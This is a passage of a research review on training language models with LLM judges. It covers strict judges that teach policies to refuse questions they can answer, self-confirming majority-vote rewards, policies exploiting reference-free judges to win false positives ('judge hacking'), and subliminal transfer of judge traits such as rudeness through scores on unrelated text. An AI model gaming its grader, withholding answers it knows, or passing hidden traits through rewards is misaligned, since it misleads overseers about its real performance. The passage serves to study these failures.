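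To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the rest, Yue and Vance removed the judge from training. They copied a judge's rejections of right answers into a fixed list and accepted wrong answers at random at the judge's usual rate. They then edited only the list entries for the twelve former-state answers.

| Source of the fixed list | Former-state answers rejected in training | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
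|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral judge, strictest setting | 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| Mistral judge, strictest setting | 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| Mistral judge, strictest setting | 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| Mistral judge, strictest setting | 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the answer key | 0 of 12 | 5% | not tested |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the answer key | 12 of 12 | 90% | not tested |

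Refusal rates are percentages of the new former-state capitals that each policy had known. The last two rows are the strongest evidence, because the grader accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. Each averages three runs. The refusal rates were 0%, 1% and 13% when the grader accepted the twelve answers, and 79%, 93% and 100% when it rejected them. The strict rows average two runs each. The policies refused at most 6% of present-day capitals in any row.

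The policy's refusals also depend on which neighbouring answers the grader rejects. When a fixed list rejected answers to whole types of question but no capitals, the policies refused 66–72% of ordinary test questions and at most 2% of questions about former-state capitals. When an arbitrary list rejected as many right answers as the Mistral judge did, Llama refused 95% of questions about former-state capitals and 60% of those about present-day capitals. For the policy to refuse only questions about former states, the grader had to reject their capitals and accept most other capitals.

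### The policy still knows the answers

Yue and Vance also prevented the trained policies from refusing. Whenever a policy began to write "I don't know" or a similar phrase, they blocked the phrase's first token and had the policy answer again. Llama trained with the strict Qwen judge then gave the right capital for 94% of the former states whose capitals it had refused to name. Across the four strict judges, the figures were 95% for Llama and 90% for Qwen. Most of these answers matched the ones the policy had given before training.

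Training had therefore changed when the policy answered much more than it had changed what the policy knew. Some knowledge was still lost. When forced to answer every test question, policies trained with the strict Qwen judge were 1.8 points less accurate than the untrained models. The loss was much larger in four Qwen runs that ended with the policy refusing every NQ-open question. When forced to answer, those policies were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

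The answer key caused those four failures. It matched text against a short list of accepted answers, and on NQ-open it rejected 37–39% of the correct ones. These rejections were spread across all kinds of questions, so the policy learned to refuse in general rather than only in one category.

### Which errors carry over to new questions

When a judge accepts wrong answers during training, the effect on the policy is mostly limited to the training questions. Yue and Vance measured how much more often a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained than other judges accepted the same answers. The difference was 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

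The policy began to memorise these answers when a question came up a second time, and the memorisation strengthened with further repetition. A judge's rejections, however, affected the policy's answers to new questions even when it had seen each training question only once.

The table compares several kinds of grading error by the share of their effect on training questions that also appeared on new ones.

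| Grading error | Share that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| A strict judge's rejections of right answers | 17–27% |
| Accepting wrong answers, including those that other judges also accept | 26% |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers on eight types of question | 77–87% |

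A judge's error carries over to new questions when it correlates with something the policy can recognise in the question or in its own answer, such as the answer's form. Policies trained with graders that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A change in form can even improve accuracy. With the OLMo judge, Llama began answering NQ-open questions in full sentences, and it got about a third of the questions it had previously missed right. The form of the answer probably also explains why Zhou's policy could fool its judge on unseen arithmetic problems, since the policy can use a clean layout for any problem.

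How much a judge's mistakes carry over to the policy depends less on whether they are acceptances or rejections than on whether they have a pattern the policy can recognise. Strict judges' mistaken rejections cluster by question more than their mistaken acceptances do, but when Yue and Vance tested whether this made rejections carry over more, they found no clear difference.

A grader's correct knowledge hardly transfers to the policy either. Yue and Vance compared trained policies with a rule applied to the untrained model, which answered each question 32 times and refused the questions where its answers agreed least. The rule refused as often as the trained policy did. On a scale where all right answers would score 100, policies trained with the answer key as grader scored 0.8 points below this rule, and those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as grader scored 0.3 points above it. *Strong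 yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Among the answers withheld by a policy trained to abstain, 84.3% would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% when a separate confidence estimate chose which of the untrained model's answers to withhold.

But their trained policy did give better answers, and in *KARL*, rewarding only correct answers raised Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions from 39% to 56%. Yue and Vance's finding that training adds little knowledge may therefore depend on their strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model. They give this caution themselves, because 22–94% of the policies' answers to new questions changed without the penalty.

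### Why the policy refuses more than its judge rejects

The strict OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused to give 89% of the former-state answers and 5% of the present-day ones. Llama also refused to give 62% of the former-state answers that this judge would have accepted, and 95% of those that the strict Qwen judge would have accepted.

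The reward partly explains these refusals. Suppose a policy can tell that a question concerns a former state but can't predict the judge's verdict on each capital. If the judge accepts 40% of its answers about former states, answering earns 0.4 on average and refusing earns 0.5, so the best policy refuses all of them. At 60%, it would answer all of them. A moderate difference in acceptance rates between two kinds of question can therefore lead the policy to refuse every question of one kind and answer every question of the other.

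This would also explain why four rejections were enough for Llama. The grader rejected four of the twelve right answers and accepted almost no wrong ones, so it accepted answers to about 8 of the 17 former-state questions, just under half. But the rule is only approximate. It predicts no refusals when the grader accepts all twelve, yet Llama refused 31% in the strict setting. Yue and Vance tried a rule based on expected reward, but it did not predict the differences between judges.

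### Why accuracy and refusal rates hide the loss

Strict judges mainly changed which answers the policies withheld. Policies trained with them withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that refused equally often but were trained with random rejections. Only 11 of the 750 ordinary PopQA test questions concerned former-state capitals that Llama knew, so refusing all of them would lower its accuracy on the test by 1.5 points.

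The loss can also occur at settings a developer might reasonably choose. With the Qwen judge set to accept as many answers as the answer key does, Llama earned nearly the same true reward as at the default threshold and gave a third as many wrong answers. But it also refused 42% of the former-state capitals it had known, though single runs ranged from 10% to 68%. With the Gemma and OLMo judges at the same acceptance rate, it refused only 3% and 7%.

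Rewarding refusals more avoids the strict threshold but doesn't fix the judge's leniency. Yue and Vance left judges at their default threshold, raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85, and stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation. The extra loss of former states disappeared, but the Qwen policy gave twice as many wrong answers with the Qwen judge as with the answer key.

Yue and Vance recommend that, before training, developers have the judge score answers that the untrained policy gives consistently and count the rejections for each kind of question. Using this check, they found a second vulnerable category, questions of the form "In what country is X?". On new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly almost every time, policies trained with strict judges refused 83%, compared with 42% for policies trained with random rejections and 3% for those trained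 with the answer key. At the more lenient setting, however, the judges caused no extra loss in this category. The check is also untested on longer text. In a trial with open-ended requests, the judges' mistaken rejections did not concentrate in particular categories, so Yue and Vance did not train policies on those requests.

### If the judge and the policy are unsure about the same things

None of these judges had the same base model as the policy. The closest pair was the Qwen3.5-9B judge and the Qwen2.5-7B policy, which belong to the same family but different generations. Judges from four developers all caused Llama to stop answering most questions about the capitals of former states, so this kind of loss doesn't require a shared base model. The experiments don't show whether a shared base model would make the loss larger.

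There is a reason to think it could. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy on one kind of question, $r$ the share of right answers that the judge rejects and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the policy treats all questions of that kind alike, refusing pays more than answering when

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)f < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the policy answers 70% of harder questions and 95% of easier ones correctly, and the judge accepts no wrong answers. If the judge rejects 20% of right answers to both kinds, answering earns an average reward of 0.56 on harder questions and 0.76 on easier ones. If the judge is instead unsure about the same questions as the policy, it might reject 40% of right answers to harder questions and 5% to easier ones. The total number of rejections is about the same, but answering harder questions now earns only 0.42. If refusing earns between 0.42 and 0.56, the policy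 answers both kinds in the first case but refuses the harder questions in the second, even though it would get 70% of them right.

Judges may well concentrate their mistaken rejections on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the judge and the policy share a base model, the problems that are hard for one might be more likely to be hard for the other, though the judge's later fine-tuning could change that.

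The policy's own uncertainty also affects how readily it learns to refuse. A group with equal rewards teaches the policy nothing, so a rejection can encourage refusals only if the policy already produces some, and it presumably produces more when it is unsure. Using only the untrained model's internal activations, Yue and Vance could predict fairly well which new questions a policy would refuse, and adding the judge's verdicts improved the prediction only slightly. Still, uncertainty alone doesn't make a policy refuse a whole category, since policies rewarded for matching their own most common untrained answer refused only 9–11% of the questions about former-state capitals.

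A shared base could also make the judge too lenient. If the policy is right on 30% of a type of question and the judge accepts all of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, answering earns an average reward of 0.58, and the policy learns to keep guessing. Yue and Vance saw a similar effect on NQ-open, where policies were less likely to refuse new questions on which only their own judge would have accepted the wrong answer. Lu and colleagues found that models accept more wrong answers from themselves and their own family than from other models. With a judge built from the policy's base model, the policy learning to guess when it should refuse may therefore be a greater risk than it learning to refuse whole categories of questions.

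## What a judge built from the policy's own model passes on through its scores

Any judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. When the judge is the policy's own model, its scores can also reward the policy for writing text to which it already assigns high probability, and can pass a preference from the judge to the policy through text that never mentions that preference. These two effects have little to do with checking answers.

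### Rewarding what the policy already says

Some training methods skip the verdict and use the judge's log-likelihood as the reward. The judge reads the policy's text $x$ after the prompt $q$, and the reward is the log of the probability that the judge would have written the same text:

$$r_J(x|q) = \log p_J(x|q)$$

If the judge is a frozen copy of the policy, this is simply the policy's own log-probability at the start of training.

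Suppose a policy gives answer A in 50% of its samples, B in 30% and C in 20%, and a copy of the policy scores each answer by its log probability. The scores are −0.69 for A, −1.20 for B and −1.61 for C. In a GRPO group of ten answers with the same proportions, the advantages are +0.92 for A, −0.48 for B and −1.59 for C. Only A becomes more likely, whether or not it is correct.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, write the average reward of a policy $\pi$ as

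$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[r_J(x|q)\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, P_J) - H(\pi) + \log Z_J$$

where $P_J$ is the judge's distribution over the texts that the task allows, $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's texts (a measure of their variety), and $Z_J$ does not depend on the policy. The KL term favours copying the judge, and the entropy term favours less variety. A policy that already matches its judge can therefore still raise its reward by repeating its favourite text more often. Subtracting the policy's current log-probability from the reward would cancel the entropy term, and the best policy would then copy the judge's whole distribution.

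Kim and Choi trained small policies to write lists of invented words or numbers under this kind of reward. In four experiments with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared the judge's scores with the untrained policy's log-likelihood. The correlation was 1.00 when the judge was the same model with a system prompt, and 0.98 when it was a fine-tuned version. But the correlations were also high with a Qwen judge, at 0.90 and 0.95, so most of the correlation comes from using likelihood as the reward rather than from using the policy's own model.

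The policy's entropy fell further when the judge was fine-tuned from the policy's own model. Between steps 50 and 80, it fell from 0.124 to 0.072 with that judge and levelled off at 0.083 with the Qwen judge.

Most judges return a verdict instead of a likelihood, so their scores depend less directly on the policy's confidence, for instance through the preference for predictable text that Wataoka and colleagues measured.

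### Three measures of a self-confirming reward

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies majority voting, which rewards only the most common answer in each group, and a softer rule that gives each answer a reward equal to the share of the group that agrees with it.

They defined three measures of what goes wrong. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$, let $r_i$ be the reward it receives, $r_i^*$ the reward a perfect checker would give, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the policy's own votes alone would give. The size of the reward errors and the coupling between reward and policy are

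$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|, \qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

The remaining measure shows whether errors tend towards too much reward or too little. With $\text{FP}$ for the average excess reward, $\text{FN}$ for the average missing reward and $a$ for the share of answers that are right, it is

$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}} - \frac{a}{1-a}$$

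Random errors would produce the subtracted ratio, because they would fall on right and wrong answers in proportion to how many there are of each. A negative value means the errors tend towards over-reward.

The earlier group of eight has two right answers, four copies of one mistake and two other wrong answers. Majority voting rewards only the four copies, so six of the eight rewards are wrong and $\rho_{\text{noise}}$ is 0.75. The votes completely determine the reward, so $\rho_{\text{selfbias}}$ is 1. FN is 0.25 and FP is 0.5, which makes $\rho_{\text{symbias}}$ +0.17. That value would suggest under-reward, although the vote wrongly rewarded twice as many answers as it wrongly rejected.

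The measure makes more sense for errors pooled over several questions. Adding a question on which seven of eight answers are right, and the vote therefore makes no errors, brings overall accuracy to 9 in 16. Random errors would then give a ratio of 9/7, and $\rho_{\text{symbias}}$ is −0.79.

### Why confident mistakes earn too much

If the most common answer is right, majority voting makes no errors. If that answer is wrong, $\rho_{\text{noise}}$ equals the share of answers that make the common mistake plus the share that are right. For example, if seven answers make the same mistake and one is right, all eight rewards are wrong. So the reward is least accurate on the mistakes the policy makes most consistently, and each update makes those mistakes more consistent.

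In the group with four copies of the mistake, the softer rule lowers $\rho_{\text{noise}}$ from 0.75 to 0.47. But GRPO standardises the rewards, so each copy of the mistake still has an advantage of +0.96, compared with +1 under majority voting. The main benefit is that right answers have an advantage of −0.58 instead of −1.

To find out which errors do the most damage, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic with majority voting and used the correct answers to fix some of the rewards.

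| Rewards repaired during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Repairing every false negative helped about as much as repairing 30% of the false positives. This may be because, in the group of eight, repairing only the false negatives gives a score of 1 to both right answers and all four copies of the mistake, so training still reinforces the mistake. Repairing only the false positives gives every answer 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group, which is better than learning the mistake.

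The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a wrong majority always includes at least as many answers as the right minority, so there are more false positives to repair. But when Tan and colleagues held the total amount of error constant in an experiment with artificial errors, over-reward was still more harmful than under-reward.

Majority voting also made the policy's answers less varied. On the arithmetic test, average accuracy rose from 41.5% to 57.4%, but the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. When training rewarded correct answers instead, these figures reached 93.2% and 95.5%. Voting had taught the policy to repeat its most common answer, even on many problems where that answer was wrong and it had sometimes found the correct one.

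Tan and colleagues also tested a prompted judge, which they class as a self-rewarding method. This judge reduced the overall coupling between reward and policy, but the coupling could stay high on wrong answers. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after training on each kind of reward.

| Policy and training problems | Untrained | Prompted judge | Majority vote | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
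| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, arithmetic | 41.5 | 48.3 | 57.4 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, arithmetic | 30.7 | 41.7 | 48.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition mathematics | 25.7 | 13.4 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mixed mathematics | 13.5 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions from many subjects | 48.7 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 56.4 |

Training on the prompted judge's verdicts did worse than training on votes in all five cases, and in two of them it left the policy less accurate than before training. Tan and colleagues propose a remedy called RLER, which instead combines the votes of several policies.

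### When self-agreement is a good enough reward

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports a case where a policy's own votes worked nearly as well as an answer key. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 matched, the shared answer earned a reward of 1 during training. If fewer matched, no answer earned a reward, though "I don't know" still earned 0.5.

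The experiment included three runs for each combination of two policies and three datasets. On a 100-point scale, policies trained on the judge's scores did 0.2 points worse on new questions than those trained with the answer key. The 95% interval was from 1.1 points worse to 0.7 points better.

This near-tie is partly due to a poor answer key. On NQ-open, where the key rejects more than a third of right answers, the policies trained on their own votes scored 2.6 and 1.1 points higher than those trained with the key. On TriviaQA and PopQA, they scored 1.2 points lower on average. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more knowledgeable judge, scored 2.0 points higher on average than those trained on their own votes.

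Several differences could explain why voting worked better here than in Tan and colleagues' experiments. The votes came from the untrained policy, so a mistake that became more common during training could not gain votes. The policy could also earn a reward by declining to answer when its samples disagreed. Finally, the aim was to teach the policy when to answer, which requires less new knowledge than solving more problems. Only about 0.8% of answers changed from wrong to right, while 1.1% went from right to wrong. Yue and Vance did not vary these features separately, so it is unclear how much each one mattered.

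Self-agreement also has to predict correctness. Yue and Vance looked for the number of agreeing samples at which the policy's answers were right half the time. At this number, which they call the calibration point, answering and refusing would earn the same on average. In five of the six combinations it was between 8 and 23, which is either well below the required 20 or reasonably close to it.

For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the calibration point was 29 votes. Answers with 20 to 28 votes earned the full reward even though they were wrong more often than right. The trained policy refused only 12% of new questions, whereas the untrained policy would have refused 29% if it had refused whenever fewer than 20 samples agreed. The trained policy scored 3.4 points below the policy trained with the answer key. Raising the requirement from 20 to 27 votes eliminated this shortfall.

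Yue and Vance tested 20 combinations of policy, dataset and required number of votes. In the 11 that required between two votes fewer and twelve votes more than the calibration point, the policy scored at most 0.9 points less than one trained with the answer key. They derived this range from the same runs, so it needs to be tested on new ones. Finding the calibration point requires some questions with known answers, and without them a developer can't tell whether a confident policy is usually right.

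### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A judge made from the policy's model can also differ from it, because developers may give the judge a system prompt or fine-tune it further. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data with no visible connection to the trait. In a 2025 paper describing the effect, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned student models on number sequences or code written by a teacher model with a trait such as a preference for a particular animal. The students acquired the trait even after filtering had removed any sign of it from the data.

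Earlier work tied this effect to a shared initialisation, meaning that teacher and student start from the same weights. The usual explanation is that giving the teacher its trait changes its weights slightly, and training the student to reproduce the teacher's output moves the student's weights part of the way in the same direction, whatever the output is about. If the student starts from different weights, there is no reason to expect the same training to move them in that direction.

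In reinforcement learning, the policy receives scores for its own text but none of the judge's text. Kim and Choi tested whether scores alone can pass on a judge's preference. The policies were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Each judge was the policy's starting model, given a preference for one animal through either a system prompt such as "You love elephants" or fine-tuning on 400 examples. The policy wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47, and the reward was the judge's log-likelihood of the list. Lists that broke the rules, for instance by including the name of either animal, received the lowest score in their group.

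Training can change a policy's animal preferences for reasons that have nothing to do with the judge's favourite. Kim and Choi therefore trained policies in pairs, with the same starting weights and prompts but with judges that preferred different animals. Let $B$ be the log-probability that a policy gives to the name of animal T minus the log-probability it gives to the name of animal E, averaged over 40 test sentences. If $\Delta B_T$ and $\Delta B_E$ are the changes in $B$ under the judges that prefer T and E, the transfer is

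$$S = \frac{\Delta B_T - \Delta B_E}{2}$$

In one case, $B$ fell by 0.096 under an otter-loving judge and by 0.139 under a beaver-loving one. Both policies moved towards beavers, but the one with the otter-loving judge moved less, so $S$ is +0.02. A positive $S$ therefore doesn't mean that training increased the policy's preference for its judge's animal.

### How often transfer occurred and how large it was

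Kim and Choi combined two policies, two ways of making the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 settings. They excluded two settings because the untrained policy broke the rules too often. In each of the other 46, they trained 8 to 28 pairs of policies for 80 steps of GRPO. Transfer was statistically significant in 17 settings at a 5% false-discovery rate, and in one more at a slightly looser threshold. In all 18, transfer was in the direction of the judge's preference. Six of these settings used only numbers.

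Kim and Choi ran additional pairs in 35 settings. In those pairs alone, the average transfer was positive in 27 settings, so the result doesn't depend on a single batch of seeds. With a stricter correction for multiple tests, 10 settings remain significant.

The effect is small. $S$ averages 0.035 across the 18 settings, which means the odds of one animal's name over the other are about 7% higher under one judge than under the other. If one policy gave the two names equal probability, the other policy would give its judge's animal 51.7% and the other animal 48.3%.

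Changes this small seldom affected what the policy said. Kim and Choi sampled answers to questions about the two animals in 12 settings. The policy's choice moved noticeably in the judge's direction in two of them, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, and in the opposite direction in another, by 0.6 points. None of these changes was significant after correction for the number of tests.

### How a score can carry an animal preference

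For the first training step, Kim and Choi approximate the transfer as

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_c d(c)\,k(c)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the sum runs over the policy's lists $c$. The term $d(c)$ is half the difference between the advantages that list $c$ would have under the two judges. The term $k(c)$ measures how much more likely the list becomes when the policy's weights move in the direction that raises $B$. Transfer thus requires the judges to disagree about lists that are connected, inside the policy, with the animals' names. Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages.

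| Stage | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | Judges with different animals score the same lists more differently than two versions of one judge do | Present in 45 of 46 settings |
| Absorption | The judge favours lists whose reinforcement also raises the probability of its animal's name | Moderately predicts transfer (correlation 0.49 over 35 settings) |
| Transfer | The effect builds up over training as the policy's lists change | Significant in 17 settings, or 18 at the looser threshold |
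| Behaviour | The change reaches the answers that the policy gives | Rare and very small in sampled answers |

Judges scoring invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. When scoring numbers, they favoured somewhat larger or smaller values depending on the animal, but this bias was unrelated to the animal's real size. Absorption is a poor predictor of transfer in individual settings, since the setting with the strongest absorption showed no detectable transfer.

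Much of what the scores pass on seems to be an association with a word more than a preference. When Kim and Choi changed the system prompt from "You love" an animal to "You hate" it, the judges' biases towards larger or smaller numbers stayed largely the same. Of the six settings, the "love" prompt produced transfer in five, the "hate" prompt in three, and a "You have read about" prompt in two. Kim and Choi also fine-tuned judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and differed only in which one the judge should prefer. These judges learned the preference but did not reproduce the positive transfer in the three settings tested.

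### Deleting the difference between two judges

Kim and Choi then scored every list with both judges in a pair. They split the reward into the average of the two scores, $c$, and half their difference, $s$, and trained on

$$r = c + \alpha s$$

This is the original reward when $\alpha = 1$, and only the shared part remains when $\alpha = 0$. The experiment used eight pairs of policies in each of two settings. Removing $s$ lowered the transfer from 0.073 to −0.034 in one setting and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, while the policies moved almost as far from their starting point as before. The part of the reward that carries the trait makes up only a few per cent of the reward's variance.

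The result at $\alpha = 0$ confirms that the measured effect comes from the judges, but it is less informative about the mechanism than it might seem, because both policies in a pair then receive the same reward and cannot differ systematically. Doubling the difference in reward could have been more informative, but it raised the transfer to 0.118 in one setting and lowered it to 0.045 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

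In the same two settings, replacing the eight scores in each group with their ranks left the transfer about the same, so the judge's ordering of the lists was enough to produce it. A yes-or-no verdict preserves much less of that ordering, and Kim and Choi did not test one. They cite earlier work by Magistrali and colleagues in which a judge's preference labels on a student's own text transmitted the judge's traits. But those labels were based on the judge's score minus a neutral judge's score, which makes the trait stand out much more.

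### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that matter more for safety. In each pair of judges, one system prompt described a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the other described a love of being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi tested 12 settings, with 40 pairs of policies in each.

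After 80 steps, transfer was significant in six settings, but in two of these it ran opposite to the judge's trait. Qwen policies that wrote numbers for the rude judge described themselves as less rude than those that wrote for the polite judge. Transfer in the expected direction was clearest for harshness in Qwen policies that wrote invented words. When the policies' choices between descriptions of themselves shifted toward the judge's trait, they did so by at most one percentage point.

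At the scale tested, the judge's scores are a weak and hard-to-predict route for passing on harmful traits. However, the runs were short, and the measure compares two policies at the end of training, so it would miss any change that both judges in a pair caused.

### The same trait in a judge with different weights

Kim and Choi tested whether the judge had to be the policy's own model by replacing only the judge. They gave the Llama policy Qwen judges and the Qwen policy Llama judges. They also used judges built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to train policies in eight settings where the own-model judge had produced transfer. The table gives the correlation between each judge's animal-related scores and the own-model judge's on the same lists.

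| Judge | Average emission | Correlation with the own-model judge | Settings with significant transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own model | 0.12–0.37 | 1 (by definition) | 18 of 46 |
| Other family, similar size | 0.13–0.35 | 0.02–0.04 | 0 of 46 |
| Same family, 8 billion parameters | 0.10–0.41 | 0.01–0.12 | 0 of 8 |
| Other family, 8 billion parameters | 0.11–0.29 | 0.02–0.12 | 0 of 8 |

The ranges cover both policies and both ways of making the judge. The count of 18 includes the setting at the looser threshold.

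The replacement judges' animal preferences affected their scores about as strongly as the original judges' preferences did. But the replacement judges favoured different lists, and reinforcing those lists had little effect on the policy's own animal preferences. Shared initialisation therefore seems to be needed for the policy to absorb a judge's preferences, but not for the judge to express them in its scores.

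None of the 46 settings showed significant transfer from the other family's judges, but this count overstates the contrast with own-model judges. The comparison with the other family used only eight pairs of policies per setting, while every setting with significant own-model transfer had at least 16. The estimate pooled over all 46 settings is better evidence, and it shows clearly larger transfer from own-model judges than from the other family's. Only eight settings used 8-billion-parameter judges, so a weaker effect could have gone undetected there.

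The results for the larger judges suggest that a shared developer and family name are not enough for this kind of transfer. It is still unclear whether a shared pretrained model is enough. Each own-model judge was the policy's exact starting checkpoint with a system prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. Kim and Choi did not test a judge that came from the same pretrained model but went through long, separate post-training, as a developer's judge may.

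## Training with a same-family judge compared with a judge from another family

Kim and Choi found no significant transfer of animal preferences when a model from another family replaced the policy's own model as judge. It is harder to tell whether such a replacement also keeps a policy from learning wrong answers, because judges from different families nearly always differ in ability too. If a policy does badly with a small same-family judge and well with a large judge from another family, the difference in ability may be the whole cause. A strong same-family judge can also hide real harm from the shared family because it makes fewer mistakes overall.

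### Eight judges for two small Qwen policies

Haosen Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. Wang fine-tuned the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter Qwen2.5 base models on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, then trained them with GRPO on the other 5,473 problems for 150 to 250 steps. The judge read the problem and the solution without a reference, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" as the next word. Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge, using eight judges and two to four seeds per pairing.

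Some judges are stricter than others, so a single cut-off score would have been unfair. For each pairing, Wang set the cut-off at the score where the judge accepted 80% of the untrained policy's right answers, and counted any wrong answer above it as a false positive. Training can only add false positives among the wrong answers that the judge used to reject, so Wang measured the share of that room that training used up:

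$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

Here $\text{FPR}_0$ is the false-positive rate before training. If the rate goes from 20% to 60%, $h$ is 0.5. The average over steps 101 to 150 measures how much the policy exploited its judge. The judge's ability is its AUC on the untrained policy's answers, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

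The table gives the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which started with 33% accuracy.

| Judge | AUC before training | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Depth of exploitation ($h$) | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
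| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

Among the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the policy least exploited the Qwen judge, which is from its own family. This doesn't show that sharing a family reduces exploitation, because the Qwen judge was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, and the OLMo judge was the worst. Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between this ability, measured by AUC, and depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the policy exploited the larger judge less.

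A better judge mostly reduced how much accuracy the policy lost. No pairing of policy and judge raised accuracy by more than 4 points on average at any stage, and some policies lost most of their ability. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, while the smaller policy's gain of 2.2 points was indistinguishable from zero.

One could also measure a judge's ability by its lead over the policy. Wang tested whether this lead matters by comparing pairs of runs chosen in advance. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter one had over the larger policy. If a larger lead protects the judge, the small policy should have taken longer to fool it, but it reached $h = 0.5$ about 3.5 times sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Wang also limits the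 result about AUC to judges used without further training, because Huang and colleagues found that policies still exploit more accurate mathematics verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones.

### Related and unrelated judges with about the same AUC

The Qwen 3B and Llama 8B judges in the table were nearly matched at the start, with AUCs of 0.844 and 0.842 and similar false-positive rates. But the policy reached a depth of 0.82 with the Qwen judge, which is from its own family, and 0.67 with the Llama judge. It took about 26 steps to reach $h = 0.5$ with the Qwen judge and 44 with the Llama judge. We would expect these differences if using a same-family judge did harm.

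OLMo 7B doesn't fit that explanation. Like Llama, it is unrelated to the policy, and its AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.829. Yet the policy exploited it about as deeply as Qwen 3B and just as fast. The three weakest judges show the same pattern, with Llama 3B at 0.83 and the small Qwen and OLMo judges at 0.98 and 0.99.

The Llama judges are the exception. If we fit a straight line to the table to predict depth of exploitation from AUC, the Qwen judges fall 0.02 below the line on average, the Llama judges 0.06 below it, and the OLMo judges 0.09 above it. We can't conclude much more from seven judges, especially since two of the Qwen judges are about 0.15 off the line in opposite directions. Without a Llama policy, we also can't tell whether Llama judges are hard for any policy to fool or only for policies from other families.

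Matching judges on this AUC has its own drawback, because Wang computed the AUC from the policy's own answers. A judge that shares the policy's blind spots would already have a lower AUC before training, so comparing it with a judge from another family with the same AUC leaves out that part of the harm and measures only what training adds. Matching on a measure that doesn't involve the policy, such as the judge's accuracy in grading a third model's answers, would avoid this.

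In one pairing, the larger policy and the judge Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, both models come from the same base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The smaller policy comes from a different base in the same family. Before training, this judge accepted 45% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 56% of the larger one's, a difference of 11 points. The Llama 3B judge also accepted more of the larger policy's wrong answers, by 9 points, presumably because a better policy makes subtler mistakes. The shared base model could therefore explain about 2 points of the difference, which is too little to interpret with only two policies.

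The results after training don't help with the comparison, because the larger policy came close to the ceiling with both judges. It reached 0.965 with this judge and 0.980 with Qwen3-0.6B, a judge from a later Qwen generation that solves the problems about as well (58.5% against 60.5%).

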